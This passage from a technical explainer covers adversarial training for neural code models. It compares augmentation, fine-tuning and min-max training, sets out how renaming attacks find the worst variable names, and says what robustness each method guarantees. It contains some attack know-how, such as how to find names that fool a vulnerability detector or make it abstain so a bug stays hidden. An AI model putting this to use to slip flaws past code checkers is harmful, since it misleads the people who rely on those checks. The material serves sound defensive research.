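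Mądry and colleagues saw something similar when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They made new adversarial examples throughout training, using either a one-step or a seven-step attack. The table gives each network's accuracy on unmodified images and on images attacked using that network's own weights.

| Trained on | Unmodified images | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
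|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% |

The network trained on one-step attacks does very well against them, scoring even higher on the attacked images than on unmodified ones, but it gets nothing right against the stronger attack. It probably learned to recognise traces of the one-step attack, as the code models of Vahdat Pour and colleagues seem to have done. Generating new examples throughout training didn't prevent this, because the weak attack kept producing the same narrow kind of example.

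Mądry and colleagues checked that a many-step search was good enough by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so a single run was usually about as good as the best of many. They acknowledge that a few much worse variants could exist where the search doesn't reach. Their evidence comes from images, whose pixels an attack can shift gradually, so it doesn't carry over to edits such as swapping one name for another.

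In their experiments on code, Bielik and Vechev explored only 20 modifications of each sample in every pass through the training data, with different ones each time, but up to 1,300 in the final test. They counted a model as robust on a sample only if none of the tested modifications produced a wrong answer. By that measure, adversarial training alone raised the robustness of an LSTM from 44.9% to 51.9%, but that of a type of graph network only from 49.1% to 49.3%.

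Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains mainly to the models reading the whole program, which meant that an edit anywhere could disturb every prediction. The limited search during training may also have contributed, and these results don't separate the two causes.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning becomes min-max training if it is repeated often enough. A second round would also have fixed `ok`. An attack on the fine-tuned detector would find that name, and training on it would raise the weight to 0 and lower the worst loss to 0.31, the same as after min-max training.

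What changes along the way is the number of weight updates between one attack and the next:

| Procedure | When the attack runs |
|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning, once | Once, before all the updates |
| Repeated adversarial fine-tuning | Again after each complete fine-tuning run |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | After every one or two passes through the data |
| Min-max training as in Cevher's loop | Before every update |

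If a model is updated many times between attacks, much of its training uses variants that were the worst for earlier weights but may no longer be. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used 150,000 training programs, so even their method makes many updates between attacks. It still counts as min-max training because it keeps rerunning the attack on the current model until training ends.

Bielik and Vechev save time by starting their min-max training from a model that they have already trained.

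Repeated fine-tuning can also keep every earlier example in the training set, while the min-max loop discards each variant after using it. Keeping the old examples stops the model from forgetting an earlier repair. The min-max loop relies on the attack instead, since a name that becomes harmful again will have a high loss and the search should find it. If the search is weak, keeping the old examples is safer.

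Repeated fine-tuning also needs a sensible stopping rule. Training should continue until a new attack on the current weights, as strong as the builder's resources allow, rarely succeeds, because success on the stored examples isn't enough.

### Why random renaming rarely finds the worst name

Random edits are much cheaper than an attack, and with only three permitted names they would soon turn up both `safe` and `ok`. Real vocabularies are far larger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models read programs with a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, the units into which a model splits code, and others use more. Suppose that 29,881 tokens can serve as the new name, that one of them is harmful, and that someone adds 1,000 copies of `greet` with names drawn uniformly at random. The chance that at least one copy has the harmful name is

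1 − (1 − 1/29,881)^1000 ≈ 3.3%

An even chance of finding the name would take about 20,700 random draws. The one to five random edits per program that Vahdat Pour and colleagues used would find it less than 0.02% of the time. If the attack needs a particular pair of names for two variables, there are about 893 million possible pairs, and 1,000 draws would have roughly a one in 890,000 chance of finding the right one.

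Even if augmentation trained on all 29,881 versions, weighted equally, the harmful name would have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that name has a loss of 2.13 and every other name has a loss of 0.31. The harmful name raises the average by only 0.00006, but it raises the maximum from 0.31 to 2.13. Augmentation minimises the average, whereas min-max training minimises the maximum, which here depends only on the harmful name.

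Random renaming works better when many names are harmful. If 100 of the 29,881 tokens fool the model, 1,000 draws have a 96.5% chance of including at least one of them. Random renaming can also help without drawing a harmful name, if the model learns to rely less on names. The 3.3% chance of training on one particular name is therefore not the chance of ending up with a robust model.

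## How is the worst variant of a program found during training?

Finding the exact worst variant of a program would take far too long, so all practical min-max training approximates the search. Some of these approximations make the training more like data augmentation.

### Why programs are harder to search than images

The attack of Mądry and colleagues on images shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, and repeats. Each step produces another image. Names in a program can't be changed gradually in this way, because there are no intermediate values between two names.

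Edits can also be combined. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight types of edit, which can form 8⁵, or 32,768, different sequences of five, not counting the choice of names. Testing each type separately isn't enough, because some edits do damage only in combination with others. For example, unrolling a `while` loop by one step had no effect by itself on one of their models, but it made other edits more harmful.

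A third difficulty is that editing tools and neural networks use different formats. The tools work on a syntax tree, which represents a program by its structure. For `if (x > 0) y = false`, the tree has one branch for the condition and another for the assignment, with names and constants at the leaves. Of the two models in these experiments, seq2seq, an LSTM, reads a sequence of word parts, and code2seq reads a sample of the paths between the tree's leaves. Each edit therefore requires running an external tool and converting its output to the model's format, and gradients can't pass back through the tool.

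### Leaving a hole for the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues deal with the type of edit and the new name separately. They apply an edit to the tree without deciding on a name, which leaves a program with a hole in it, called a sketch. Renaming `len` in `greet` gives this one:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    int HOLE = strlen(name);
    memcpy(buf, name, HOLE + 1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
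}
```

Seven of their eight edits, all except loop unrolling, leave a hole to fill in. The hole may stand for a variable in dead code, the text in a print statement or the name of a caught exception.

For an attacker who may make k edits in a row, the search works as follows:

1. List every sequence of k edit types.
2. Apply each sequence to the program, leaving holes.
3. Fill the holes with the tokens that seem likely to raise the loss most.
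4. Compute the loss of the completed program, and keep the program if its loss is the highest so far.

Step 3 uses a version of the gradient method of Yefet and colleagues, which writes a name as a list of 0s with a single 1. The network multiplies this list by a matrix to get the token's embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. One gradient computation can therefore score every token in the vocabulary:

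score of token j = e_j · g

Here e_j is the embedding of token j, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at the hole. If a hole appears more than once, the method averages the gradients.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers. In the sketch above, the gradient is (0.4, −1.2) at the first hole and (0.6, −0.8) at the second, which average to (0.5, −1.0). Three candidate names then score as follows:

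| Name | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | (1, 1) | 0.5 × 1 − 1.0 × 1 = −0.5 |
| `ok` | (2, 0) | 0.5 × 2 − 1.0 × 0 = 1.0 |
| `safe` | (1, −1.5) | 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 1.5 = 2.0 |

The attack puts `safe` in both places. If a sketch has holes for two different variables, the attack gives them different names, so that the program still works.

The scores are estimates that assume the loss keeps changing at the rate measured at the placeholder token. A real name may be far from the placeholder, and the loss may curve in between, so `ok` might raise the loss more than `safe` despite its lower score. Ramakrishnan and colleagues take one gradient step and accept its top candidate, so they would miss such cases.

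### How hard is the exact search?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of edits is, in general, PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and most theorists believe no fast method exists for solving one. The corresponding problem for images is NP-complete, and most theorists believe NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-hard ones.

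The proof relies on finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the string if it finishes in the right kind of state. Given several automata, deciding whether they all accept some common string was already known to be as hard as anything in PSPACE. The proof turns that question into an attack on a program:

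1. The program has one variable for each automaton, which holds the automaton's current state.
2. One edit takes a letter and changes every variable to the state its automaton would enter after reading that letter. A second edit does nothing, so that shorter strings count too.
3. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

A sequence of edits now spells out a string, and the highest possible loss is 1 exactly when all the automata accept some common string. Anyone who could always find the worst sequence could therefore determine whether such a string exists.

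The proof relies on very long sequences of edits. With m automata of up to n states each, the shortest common string may have as many as n^m letters, so the proof allows the attacker n^m edits. For ten automata with ten states each, that is ten billion edits to one program, whereas the experiments allowed one or five. If the number of edits is fixed, the number of possible sequences grows only polynomially, and the theorem no longer applies. The proof also uses an edit that changes the values the program assigns, and a loss that doesn't come from a neural network. If the usual beliefs about PSPACE are right, the theorem rules out a fast method that works for every set of edits and every loss, but it doesn't show that the worst single renaming is hard to find.

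With one edit, trying every variant would take too much computation. Seven sketches with one hole each and a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens give 105,000 variants, plus the one with the unrolled loop. For 150,000 training programs, that is about 16 billion runs of the model for each pass through the data. The gradient method replaces the 15,000 runs for each hole with a single gradient computation and a check of the result.

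### What is settled before training begins

Even this faster search was too slow to run in full for every batch, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues simplified it further. They trained only with k = 1, because they had found that the resulting models also held up fairly well against five edits. They also generated all the sketches before training, so they didn't have to run the tree-editing tools in the training loop.

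Generating the sketches early also fixes the location of each edit. The renaming edit replaces one randomly chosen local variable with a hole. If that variable is `len` in `greet`, the model never trains on `greet` with `buf` renamed, however harmful that would be. Dead code and print statements are placed randomly at either the beginning or the end of the function.

The names in the holes are more recent, because the training procedure refilled them after every one or two passes through the data. Running times from their later tests help explain why it didn't refill them more often. For code2seq, generating 200,000 sketches took 10 minutes, but filling the holes took 120. At that rate, refilling the 1.2 million training sketches (eight for each of 150,000 programs) once would take about 12 hours.

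Only the type of edit depends on the model's latest weights, and every program in a batch gets the same type. Suppose a batch contains two programs. Renaming gives them losses of 2.0 and 0.2, and adding a print statement gives 1.0 and 1.6. The print statement has the higher total loss, 2.6 against 2.2, so the model trains on it for both programs, although renaming gives a higher loss on the first.

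The parts of a training example thus differ in age:

| Part of the example | When it is chosen | How it is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the edit | Before training | At random |
| New name or text | Every one or two passes | By gradient, on the weights at that time |
| Type of edit | Every batch | Highest total loss on the current weights |

In practice, min-max training of this kind is partly precomputed. Unlike a fixed list of added programs, the edits still depend on the model being trained, but they are limited to locations sampled at the start.

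The loss on unmodified programs has a weight of 0.4, which moves the method further from the pure objective. With this weighting, lowering that loss by 0.3 exactly offsets raising the worst-case loss by 0.2.

### Choosing where to edit

Choosing the place of an edit at random weakens the search. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) choose the place and the new token together. They call each possible place for an edit a "site". A site might be a variable that could be renamed or a line where a print statement could be added.

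Each site i has a switch z_i, which is 1 if the attack edits that site and 0 if it doesn't. It also has a list u_i of 0s with a single 1, which marks the new token. If P_i is the original token in the same notation, the network receives

(1 − z_i) × P_i + z_i × u_i

Each site has a switch that keeps the original token at 0 and substitutes the new one at 1. The attacker may turn on at most k switches, and a variable that occurs several times counts as one site.

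To use gradients, Srikant and colleagues allow fractions during the search. If a switch is at 0.7, the network receives a blend of 30% `len` and 70% of the combined candidate names. The attack takes a gradient step, returns the numbers to their permitted ranges and repeats. At the end it treats the fractions as probabilities and draws definite sites and tokens from them, so the result is a real program.

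Srikant and colleagues made two refinements. The first alternates between improving the switches with the tokens held fixed and improving the tokens with the switches held fixed. Each round takes twice as much computation as changing both at once, but the search settled after about three rounds instead of ten. The second refinement averages the loss over ten small random shifts of the input. This smooths out the jumps in the loss that slight changes to the input cause, which make the gradient at a single point unreliable.

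They tested the attack on 2,800 Python functions whose names an LSTM had predicted perfectly. The success rate is the share of name parts that the edits made the model get wrong. With edits at one site, the search of Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a success rate of 19.9%. Choosing the site as well raised this to 23.2%, and smoothing raised it to 30.3%. With five sites, the rates were 37.5%, 43.5% and 51.7%. Random edits at random sites had no effect on these functions.

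A better attack also makes a better inner maximisation. Srikant and colleagues trained the same kind of model with the older search and with their own, and attacked each model by all three methods, using one site:

| Training | Older search | Site also chosen | Site chosen, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Min-max, older search | 18.0% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| Min-max, site chosen with smoothing | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.8% |

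Training with the stronger search helped against every attack, including the one that used the older, weaker search. The model trained with the older search therefore still had weaknesses that the same search could exploit, as well as some that it missed. Attack success rates don't measure how much training with the stronger search reduced accuracy on ordinary code.

### How often to renew the attack

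If attacking more thoroughly helps, attacking more often might seem bound to help too. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, found that it can hurt when a model has been pre-trained. Their method has two stages. In pre-training, without labels, the network learns to represent a program, a randomly edited copy and an adversarial copy in similar ways. Fine-tuning for a particular task then follows a schedule that they call staggered adversarial training:

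1. Train on every batch of unmodified programs.
2. Go through the batches again. Attack the current model on each batch and train at once on the edited programs.
3. Repeat both steps for the next pass, or run step 2 only on every second, fifth or tenth pass.

The attack in step 2 always uses the model's current weights, so the examples don't become outdated as they do when training reuses names from an earlier pass. The schedule changes the share of training that uses adversarial examples.

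The best schedule ran step 2 once per pass. The table gives F1 scores for summarising Python functions, on unmodified code and under attack. ContraCode is an earlier pre-training method that uses only random edits.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial edits | Ordinary | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Random and adversarial edits | Attack on every batch | 33.0 | 32.7 |
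| Random and adversarial edits | Staggered | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.0 | 39.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the staggered schedule, since changing the pre-training method adds only about a point. Jia and colleagues argue that attacking every batch makes the network forget what it learned in pre-training. The weights did move furthest from their pre-trained values when every batch was attacked, by a distance of 323, compared with 233 under the staggered schedule and 208 under ordinary fine-tuning.

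However, the schedules they compared differ in more than timing. As the procedure is written, the staggered schedule goes through the data twice in each round, once unmodified and once attacked, so some of the improvement may come from the additional updates or the clean programs. The score on unmodified code did rise well above that of ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit also depended on the task. Under attack, the staggered schedule scored 8 points higher than constant attacks on Python summaries and 2.7 higher on Java summaries, but only 0.1 higher on code completion and 0.3 higher on recognising pairs of programs that do the same thing.

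### The choices between augmentation and min-max

Four choices determine where a method, whatever its name, falls between augmentation and min-max training: which weights the attack targets, how often it runs, whether it searches for the worst variant or takes a random one, and whether the model also trains on clean programs. At the augmentation end, Liu and colleagues prepared 32 sets of edited requests before fine-tuning any model on them. At the min-max end, Mądry and colleagues attacked the current weights before every update and trained only on the resulting examples.

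| Method | Weights attacked | How often | Variant | Clean programs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None | Never | Random | Depends on the mixture |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier model | Once | Found by attack | Yes |
| Yin and colleagues | Same model before fine-tuning | Once | Found by attack | Yes, 70% of the mixture |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, with random names | Current, for the type of edit only | Every batch | Worst type, random name | Yes, weight 0.4 |
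| Ramakrishnan and colleagues, full method | Current for the type, slightly old for the name | Type every batch, name every one or two passes | Worst found | Yes, weight 0.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | Current | Every batch in the adversarial half of each pass | Worst found | Yes, in the other half |
| Mądry and colleagues (images) | Current | Every batch | Worst found | No |

The version with random names falls between augmentation and adversarial training because it fills the holes at random, as augmentation would, but picks the type of edit that hurts the current model most.

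### Shifting embeddings instead of editing programs

All of these methods, once they have found a variant, train on real inputs. Another approach avoids the discrete search by changing the numbers that represent a program and leaving its text alone. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, introduced a method of this kind called SPACE. If E(x) is the list of embeddings for program x, SPACE aims to

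minimise over θ: the average over D of [ the maximum over shifts δ of size at most ε of L(θ, E(x) + δ, y) ]

The shift δ can be arbitrarily small, so the attack used on images works here almost unchanged. Li and colleagues add two rules for programs. Only names may shift, since even a small shift to a keyword such as `if` might change what the code means. Every occurrence of a name must shift by the same amount, as in a consistent renaming.

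For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. Start with a shift of zero for every name.
2. Run the network and record the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Move each name's shift a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and scale it back if it has grown larger than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has run K times.
5. Update the weights with the average of the K recorded gradients.

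SPACE first runs the network before applying any shift, so the unmodified program contributes 1/K of each update. This includes the clean loss without a separate term, and SPACE also uses the gradients it computes along the way.

Li and colleagues tested SPACE on vulnerability detection with the Devign functions (they call the dataset Defects4J but credit it to the Devign paper). They used GraphCodeBERT, a model similar to CodeBERT that also takes as input how values pass between variables. They attacked it with MHM, the renaming attack of Zhang and colleagues, and with ALERT, which searches for names that mislead the model but still seem natural. The last two columns give attack success rates.

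| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 55.2% | 77.0% |
| Edited programs added | 63.5% | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| Searched shifts of every token | 64.5% | 52.4% | 73.5% |
| Random shifts of names only | 65.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Searched shifts of names only (SPACE) | 66.1% | 44.3% | 65.9% |

SPACE improved both accuracy and robustness. Much of the benefit came from shifting names at random, which reduced ALERT's success by about 7 points. Searching for the worst shift reduced it by another 4. Shifting names at random also worked better than searching for the worst shift of every token. ALERT still succeeded on about two-thirds of the functions that SPACE had classified correctly.

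SPACE also helped with code search. When Li and colleagues applied a fixed set of edits to the code, CodeBERT's average search score fell by 5.5 points with ordinary training and by 1.9 with SPACE. They chose the edits without using the model, so this was an easier test.

### A region with no programs in it

The permitted set S(x) consists of programs, but SPACE searches a region of embeddings in which the original may be the only program. Each name has its own point in the embedding space, and there may be no other name's point within a distance ε of it. Li and colleagues call their examples "virtual" because the shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to any text.

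The detector with three names shows how the search can miss the worst name. Suppose a name's embedding is a single number a, with `len` at 0, `ok` at 5 and `safe` at 6, and the detector computes a name's weight as −0.5 × a. This gives `ok` a weight of −2.5 and `safe` a weight of −3, as before. With ε = 1, the search covers only the numbers from −1 to 1. The highest loss in that range is 0.47, at a = 1. The loss for `safe` is 2.13, but its embedding is outside the range.

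Training at a = 1 may still help, because the detector uses the same slope everywhere. If training flattens the slope from −0.5 to −0.1, the weight of `safe` rises to −0.6 and its loss falls to 0.51. But if the weight instead stayed at 0 until a reached 2 and only then dropped towards −3, the loss would be the same at every point the search can reach, and training would leave `safe` as harmful as before. Real networks can be nonlinear in this way, so low loss near a name does not prove that loss is low at other names.

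A larger ε would bring `safe` within reach, but it would also allow many more points that aren't names. The model would have to give the right answer at all of them, and it might do so by ignoring information in names that it needs for ordinary code.

SPACE cannot represent some renamings, however large ε is. It shifts the embeddings of existing tokens, but models such as CodeBERT split long names into several tokens, so a new name may have more tokens than the old one. Comments and dead code also add tokens, so SPACE cannot represent those changes either. Embedding training therefore includes points that no attacker can produce and omits programs that an attacker can, so the result of even a perfect search within the region wouldn't hold for S(x).

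SPACE gave little protection against real renamings in a later retest. *Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on three models and five datasets, against MHM, ALERT and a third attack, CODA. The average attack success rate rose after training with SPACE, from 58.9% to 60.2% for CodeBERT, from 63.7% to 65.6% for GraphCodeBERT and from 55.8% to 62.8% for UniXCoder.

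The retest doesn't prove that the empty region is the cause. On the Devign functions, SPACE helped GraphCodeBERT a little, lowering ALERT's success rate from 80.6% to 76.0% and MHM's from 87.4% to 84.3%. MHM's success rate against the undefended model was also far higher than the 55.2% that Li and colleagues had measured, so the two teams must have trained their models or run the attack differently. Wang and colleagues were also testing SPACE as a competitor to their own method. Even so, SPACE's benefit disappears on average across 15 combinations of dataset and attack, so it can't be very dependable.

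### Noise in training and in use

The competing method MARVEL also shifts the embeddings of names, but it trains two copies of a network together, one on programs with shifted embeddings and the other on clean programs. The shifts begin as random noise, which is larger for names that receive more of the network's attention. Three gradient steps then make the shifts more harmful.

Each copy learns partly from the right answers and partly from the other copy. Its loss is

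0.7 × (loss on the right answer) + 0.3 × (difference between the two copies' predicted probabilities)

The first copy is meant to pass on its resistance to changed names, and the second its accuracy on ordinary code. After this stage, Wang and colleagues freeze both networks and train a final classifier that takes the internal representations of both as input.

MARVEL lowered the average attack success rate to 30.2% for CodeBERT, 34.2% for GraphCodeBERT and 28.6% for UniXCoder, about half the original rates. Accuracy on unmodified programs never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, and in some cases it rose. On the Devign functions, however, the CODA attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time against all three models.

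MARVEL keeps adding random noise to names when the finished model is in use, though without the gradient steps, and this may explain the difference from SPACE more than the search does. Wang and colleagues say the noise weakens the influence of names on the answer. If the noise changes from run to run, it also makes the model harder to attack by trial and error, because an attacker can't tell whether a new name or the noise changed the score. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the scores from several runs for each name, so an attack designed for MARVEL might remove part of the measured protection.

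Wang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on the task of identifying a program's author. ALERT succeeded against CodeBERT 38.0% of the time with no defence, 41.2% with two copies of the model that both received clean programs, 20.0% with a single noisy network and 9.2% with the full method. The noise was therefore essential, and the second copy helped. Against UniXCoder, ALERT succeeded more often with a single noisy network (64.9%) than with no defence (45.6%). The test set had only 132 programs, so a handful could account for some of these differences.

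### Later variants

Embedding training has since spread to other tasks. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to help models identify the type of a vulnerability and the lines that contain it. The procedure resembles MARVEL's. It shifts the embeddings of names over several gradient steps, with larger shifts for the names that matter most to the model, and updates two networks along the way. It raised CodeT5's F1 score for vulnerability types from 62.5 to 74.8, with the largest benefit for rare types. The shifts made up for a shortage of labelled examples, which is the traditional purpose of data augmentation. The F1 score measures how well the model handles ordinary test functions, not how well it resists an attacker who searches for harmful names, although Chen and colleagues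 describe the improvement as better robustness.

Other recent work avoids searching for the worst variant during training. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) describes both SPACE and data augmentation as methods that depend on further training, and proposes an alternative called ENBECOME. It doesn't change the model's weights or need access to them, and it reports a certified limit within which edits can't change the model's answer.

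## What does each method guarantee?

A low training loss can guarantee that some attacks will fail, but only attacks that use the variants the loss covers. If a two-class detector's loss on a variant is below ln 2 (about 0.693), it gives the right answer a probability above 0.5 and so classifies that variant correctly. With more than two classes, a loss below ln 2 still guarantees a correct answer, but the model may also be right at a higher loss.

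### What a low average allows

Training on random renamings lowers the average loss over the names it samples. Take a very favourable case, in which someone has computed the loss of `greet` under all 29,881 names that could replace `len`, and the average is 0.01. Markov's inequality limits how many of those names can be harmful. For values that are never negative, the share at or above a threshold is at most the average divided by the threshold:

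0.01 / 0.693 ≈ 1.44%

If the average loss is at most 0.01, no more than about 1.44% of the 29,881 names can have a loss of 0.693 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.01. That still allows about 431 harmful names, and an attacker needs only one. Ruling out even one would require an average below 0.693 / 29,881, or about 0.000023.

In practice nobody computes the loss for every name, but a random sample supports a weaker claim. If the detector is right under 1,000 fresh random names, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all names, or about 89, are harmful. The names must be fresh because the model may have memorised the ones it trained on.

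This guarantee is useful against a programmer who picks names without thinking about the detector, but weak against an attacker who searches for names that fool it. Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec on methods it had named correctly. The model still named 34.1% of them correctly when the attacker tried random names, and 6.0% when the attacker used gradients to choose the same number of names. The random attacker had several tries at each method, so the 34.1% understates how well the model handles a single random name.

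### What stored examples prove

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers the loss on a fixed list of examples. If every example on the list ends up with a loss below 0.693, none of them will fool the model. If the list has 2,000 examples and their average loss is 0.01, at most 28 can still fool the model, by Markov's inequality.

Results for the variants on the list guarantee nothing about other variants. They don't even support the statistical claim about the share of harmful names, because an attack's examples aren't a random sample.

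### What a low worst-case loss proves

Min-max training lowers the highest loss among the variants in S(x). If that loss is below 0.693 for a training program, every variant's loss is too, so no permitted edit can change the detector's answer from right to wrong.

The objective averages these worst losses over the training programs, so Markov's inequality again gives a bound, this time on the share of programs with any harmful variant. If the average worst loss is 0.01, at most 1.44% of training programs have one, or 144 out of 10,000. With random augmentation, all 10,000 programs could have an average loss of 0.01 over their variants, and each could still have harmful names.

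This guarantee requires the exact worst loss, which the search rarely finds. The search reports the highest loss it came across, and

highest loss found ≤ true worst loss

If the search finds a loss of 0.4, the true worst loss might be 0.4 or 3. So a search can prove that a program is vulnerable, but it can't prove that a program is safe unless it tries every variant. Bielik and Vechev's robustness figures are therefore upper limits. They chose modifications largely at random, and one they didn't try could still fool a model they counted as robust.

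A proof needs a number that is certain to be at least as high as the true worst loss. Interval bound propagation is one way to get such a number. It passes a range of possible inputs through the network at once and computes the range of possible outputs. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, explain that these ranges are loose and that the method is hard to apply to large networks such as BERT, the language model that CodeBERT's design is based on.

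The attacker must also stay within S(x). If S(x) contains only renamings, even an exact search proves nothing about an added comment.

### Programs outside the training set

A deployed detector mostly processes programs outside its training set, which the min-max guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose the training set has many functions that copy text with `memcpy` and few that use `strcpy`. The detector could learn to ignore variable names around `memcpy`, where the attack kept exploiting them, but still rely on names around `strcpy`.

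Ordinary accuracy can also drop on new programs, but robustness is harder to carry over because the model must get every variant right. Suppose a model had a 99.9% chance of being right on each variant of a new program, independently of the others. With 1,000 variants, it would have only a 37% chance of being right on all of them. Real errors aren't independent, so the true chance could be much higher, but a small error rate per variant can still leave many programs open to attack.

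Bielik and Vechev saw a few failures of this kind. They trained a model to answer only when it was almost certain, but it still made mistakes on several test samples. Those samples contained code structures that were absent from the training programs and that the permitted modifications couldn't create. Attacking a fresh set of programs gives a better idea of how the model will perform in use, though the search may again miss the worst variants.

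### Giving every variable a standard name

A simple way to rule out renaming attacks is to hide the names from the model. Before the model reads a program, a tool replaces every name the programmer chose with a standard one, numbered by order of appearance. `greet` becomes:

```c
void FUN1(const char *VAR1) {
    char VAR2[16];
    int VAR3 = strlen(VAR1);
    memcpy(VAR2, VAR1, VAR3 + 1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", VAR2);
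}
```

The names `strlen`, `memcpy` and `printf` stay because they belong to C's standard library. If someone renames `len` to `total`, or renames all three variables at once, the tool still produces exactly this text. Write N(x) for the standard version of x and f for the model. For every renaming x′,

N(x′) = N(x), and therefore f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

This holds for every program, including new ones, and requires no search. It would hold even for an untrained model, so it guarantees a consistent answer but not a correct one.

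The numbering mustn't depend on the original names. If the tool numbered variables alphabetically, for example, an attacker could change the numbers by renaming variables. The tool must replace common names as well as rare ones. *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning* (2020) uses placeholders such as VAR1 only for names too rare to be in the model's vocabulary. This improves accuracy because the placeholders still show where the same variable recurs. But an attacker can rename a variable to a common name, which reaches the model unchanged.

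Other edits can still change the model's input. An unused variable declared at the start of `greet`'s body would become VAR2, which would turn `buf` into VAR3 and `len` into VAR4.

The model loses whatever information the names carried. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020) describes names as a rich but secondary source of information about what code does, after its syntactic structure, and notes that networks reading code as plain text rely mostly on names. Yefet and colleagues measured the effect of this loss on code2vec. In the table, F1 is the score without an attack, and the last column gives the share of methods on which a renaming attack failed.

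| Model | F1 | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 6.0% |
| Variable names removed, no retraining | 80.0 | 100% |
| Retrained without variable names | 90.4 | 100% |
| Retrained with names, vocabulary of 100,000 | 99.0 | 2.6% |

The original model scores 100 because the test includes only methods that it named correctly. This puts the other models at a disadvantage, since the test leaves out any methods that only they name correctly. But the model retrained with names lost just one point, so most of the 9.6-point drop comes from removing the names.

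How much performance a model loses when names are replaced depends on the task. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) replaced names with random or shuffled ones and found that performance fell significantly, especially in code search when function names changed. A search for "print a greeting" has much less to match once `greet` has become `FUN1`. Standard names are probably better suited to vulnerability detection, since variable names don't affect whether `greet` overflows.

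### Ignoring part of the program, or declining to answer

Bielik and Vechev combine min-max training with two other techniques. One lets the model decline to answer, and the other removes the parts of a program that a prediction doesn't need.

To let the model decline, they add "abstain" to its possible answers. If p is the probability of the right type and a is the probability of abstaining, the loss is

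−ln(o × p + a)

where o is a weight that controls how much the model gains by attempting an answer. Suppose p is 0.2 and a is 0.7. With o = 1 the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, whereas without the option to abstain it would be −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The model therefore loses little by admitting that it's unsure. It could also bring its loss to zero by always abstaining, so training starts with a high value of o, equal to the number of possible types, and lowers it gradually. After training, Bielik and Vechev set a confidence threshold below which the model gives no answer.

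The second technique represents each program as a graph and works as follows:

1. Use gradients to find which nodes of the graph matter for each prediction.
2. Delete as many kinds of connection as possible, while keeping a path from every important node to the place of the prediction.
3. Run min-max training on the smaller graphs, starting from the existing weights.
4. Repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.

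In their example, the model has to predict the type that a call to `parseInt` returns, and the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments are enough to do so. Once the graph has no path from the variable `hex` to this prediction, renaming `hex` to `color` can't affect it. For that prediction, the guarantee is as strong as with standard names, but the model can still use names where they help. The rule for deleting connections looks only at the types of the nodes and connections, so an attacker can't restore a connection by renaming something.

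A single model trained this way made predictions for only 17% to 20% of the samples. Bielik and Vechev therefore wrote its predicted types into the programs, trained another model on the remaining samples, and repeated this until new models added no more predictions. The table gives results for two graph networks, GGNN and GNT. A sample counts as robust if the model was right or abstained under every modification they tried.

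| Training | GGNN accuracy | GGNN robustness | GNT accuracy | GNT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| Min-max only | 86.1% | 57.9% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| Full method, answering every sample | 87.7% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| Full method, abstaining on about 70% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The third row is the fairest comparison with the first two, because the models in all three rows answer every sample. The full method raised GGNN's robustness by 14.9 points over ordinary training without reducing its accuracy, while min-max training alone raised robustness by 5.8 points.

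The last row looks better than it is, because a model that always abstained would be 100% robust by this measure. GNT kept the right answer under every modification for 90.0% of the samples it had originally answered correctly, and GGNN did so for 75.5%. On nearly all the rest, some modification made the model abstain. If a vulnerability detector behaved like this, an attacker could hide a bug by making the detector abstain, unless someone then checked the code by hand.

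None of these figures is a proof, but the smaller graphs make proofs more realistic. Bielik and Vechev note that for some predictions, so little of the program remains that one could make the search exact by trying every permitted renaming.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

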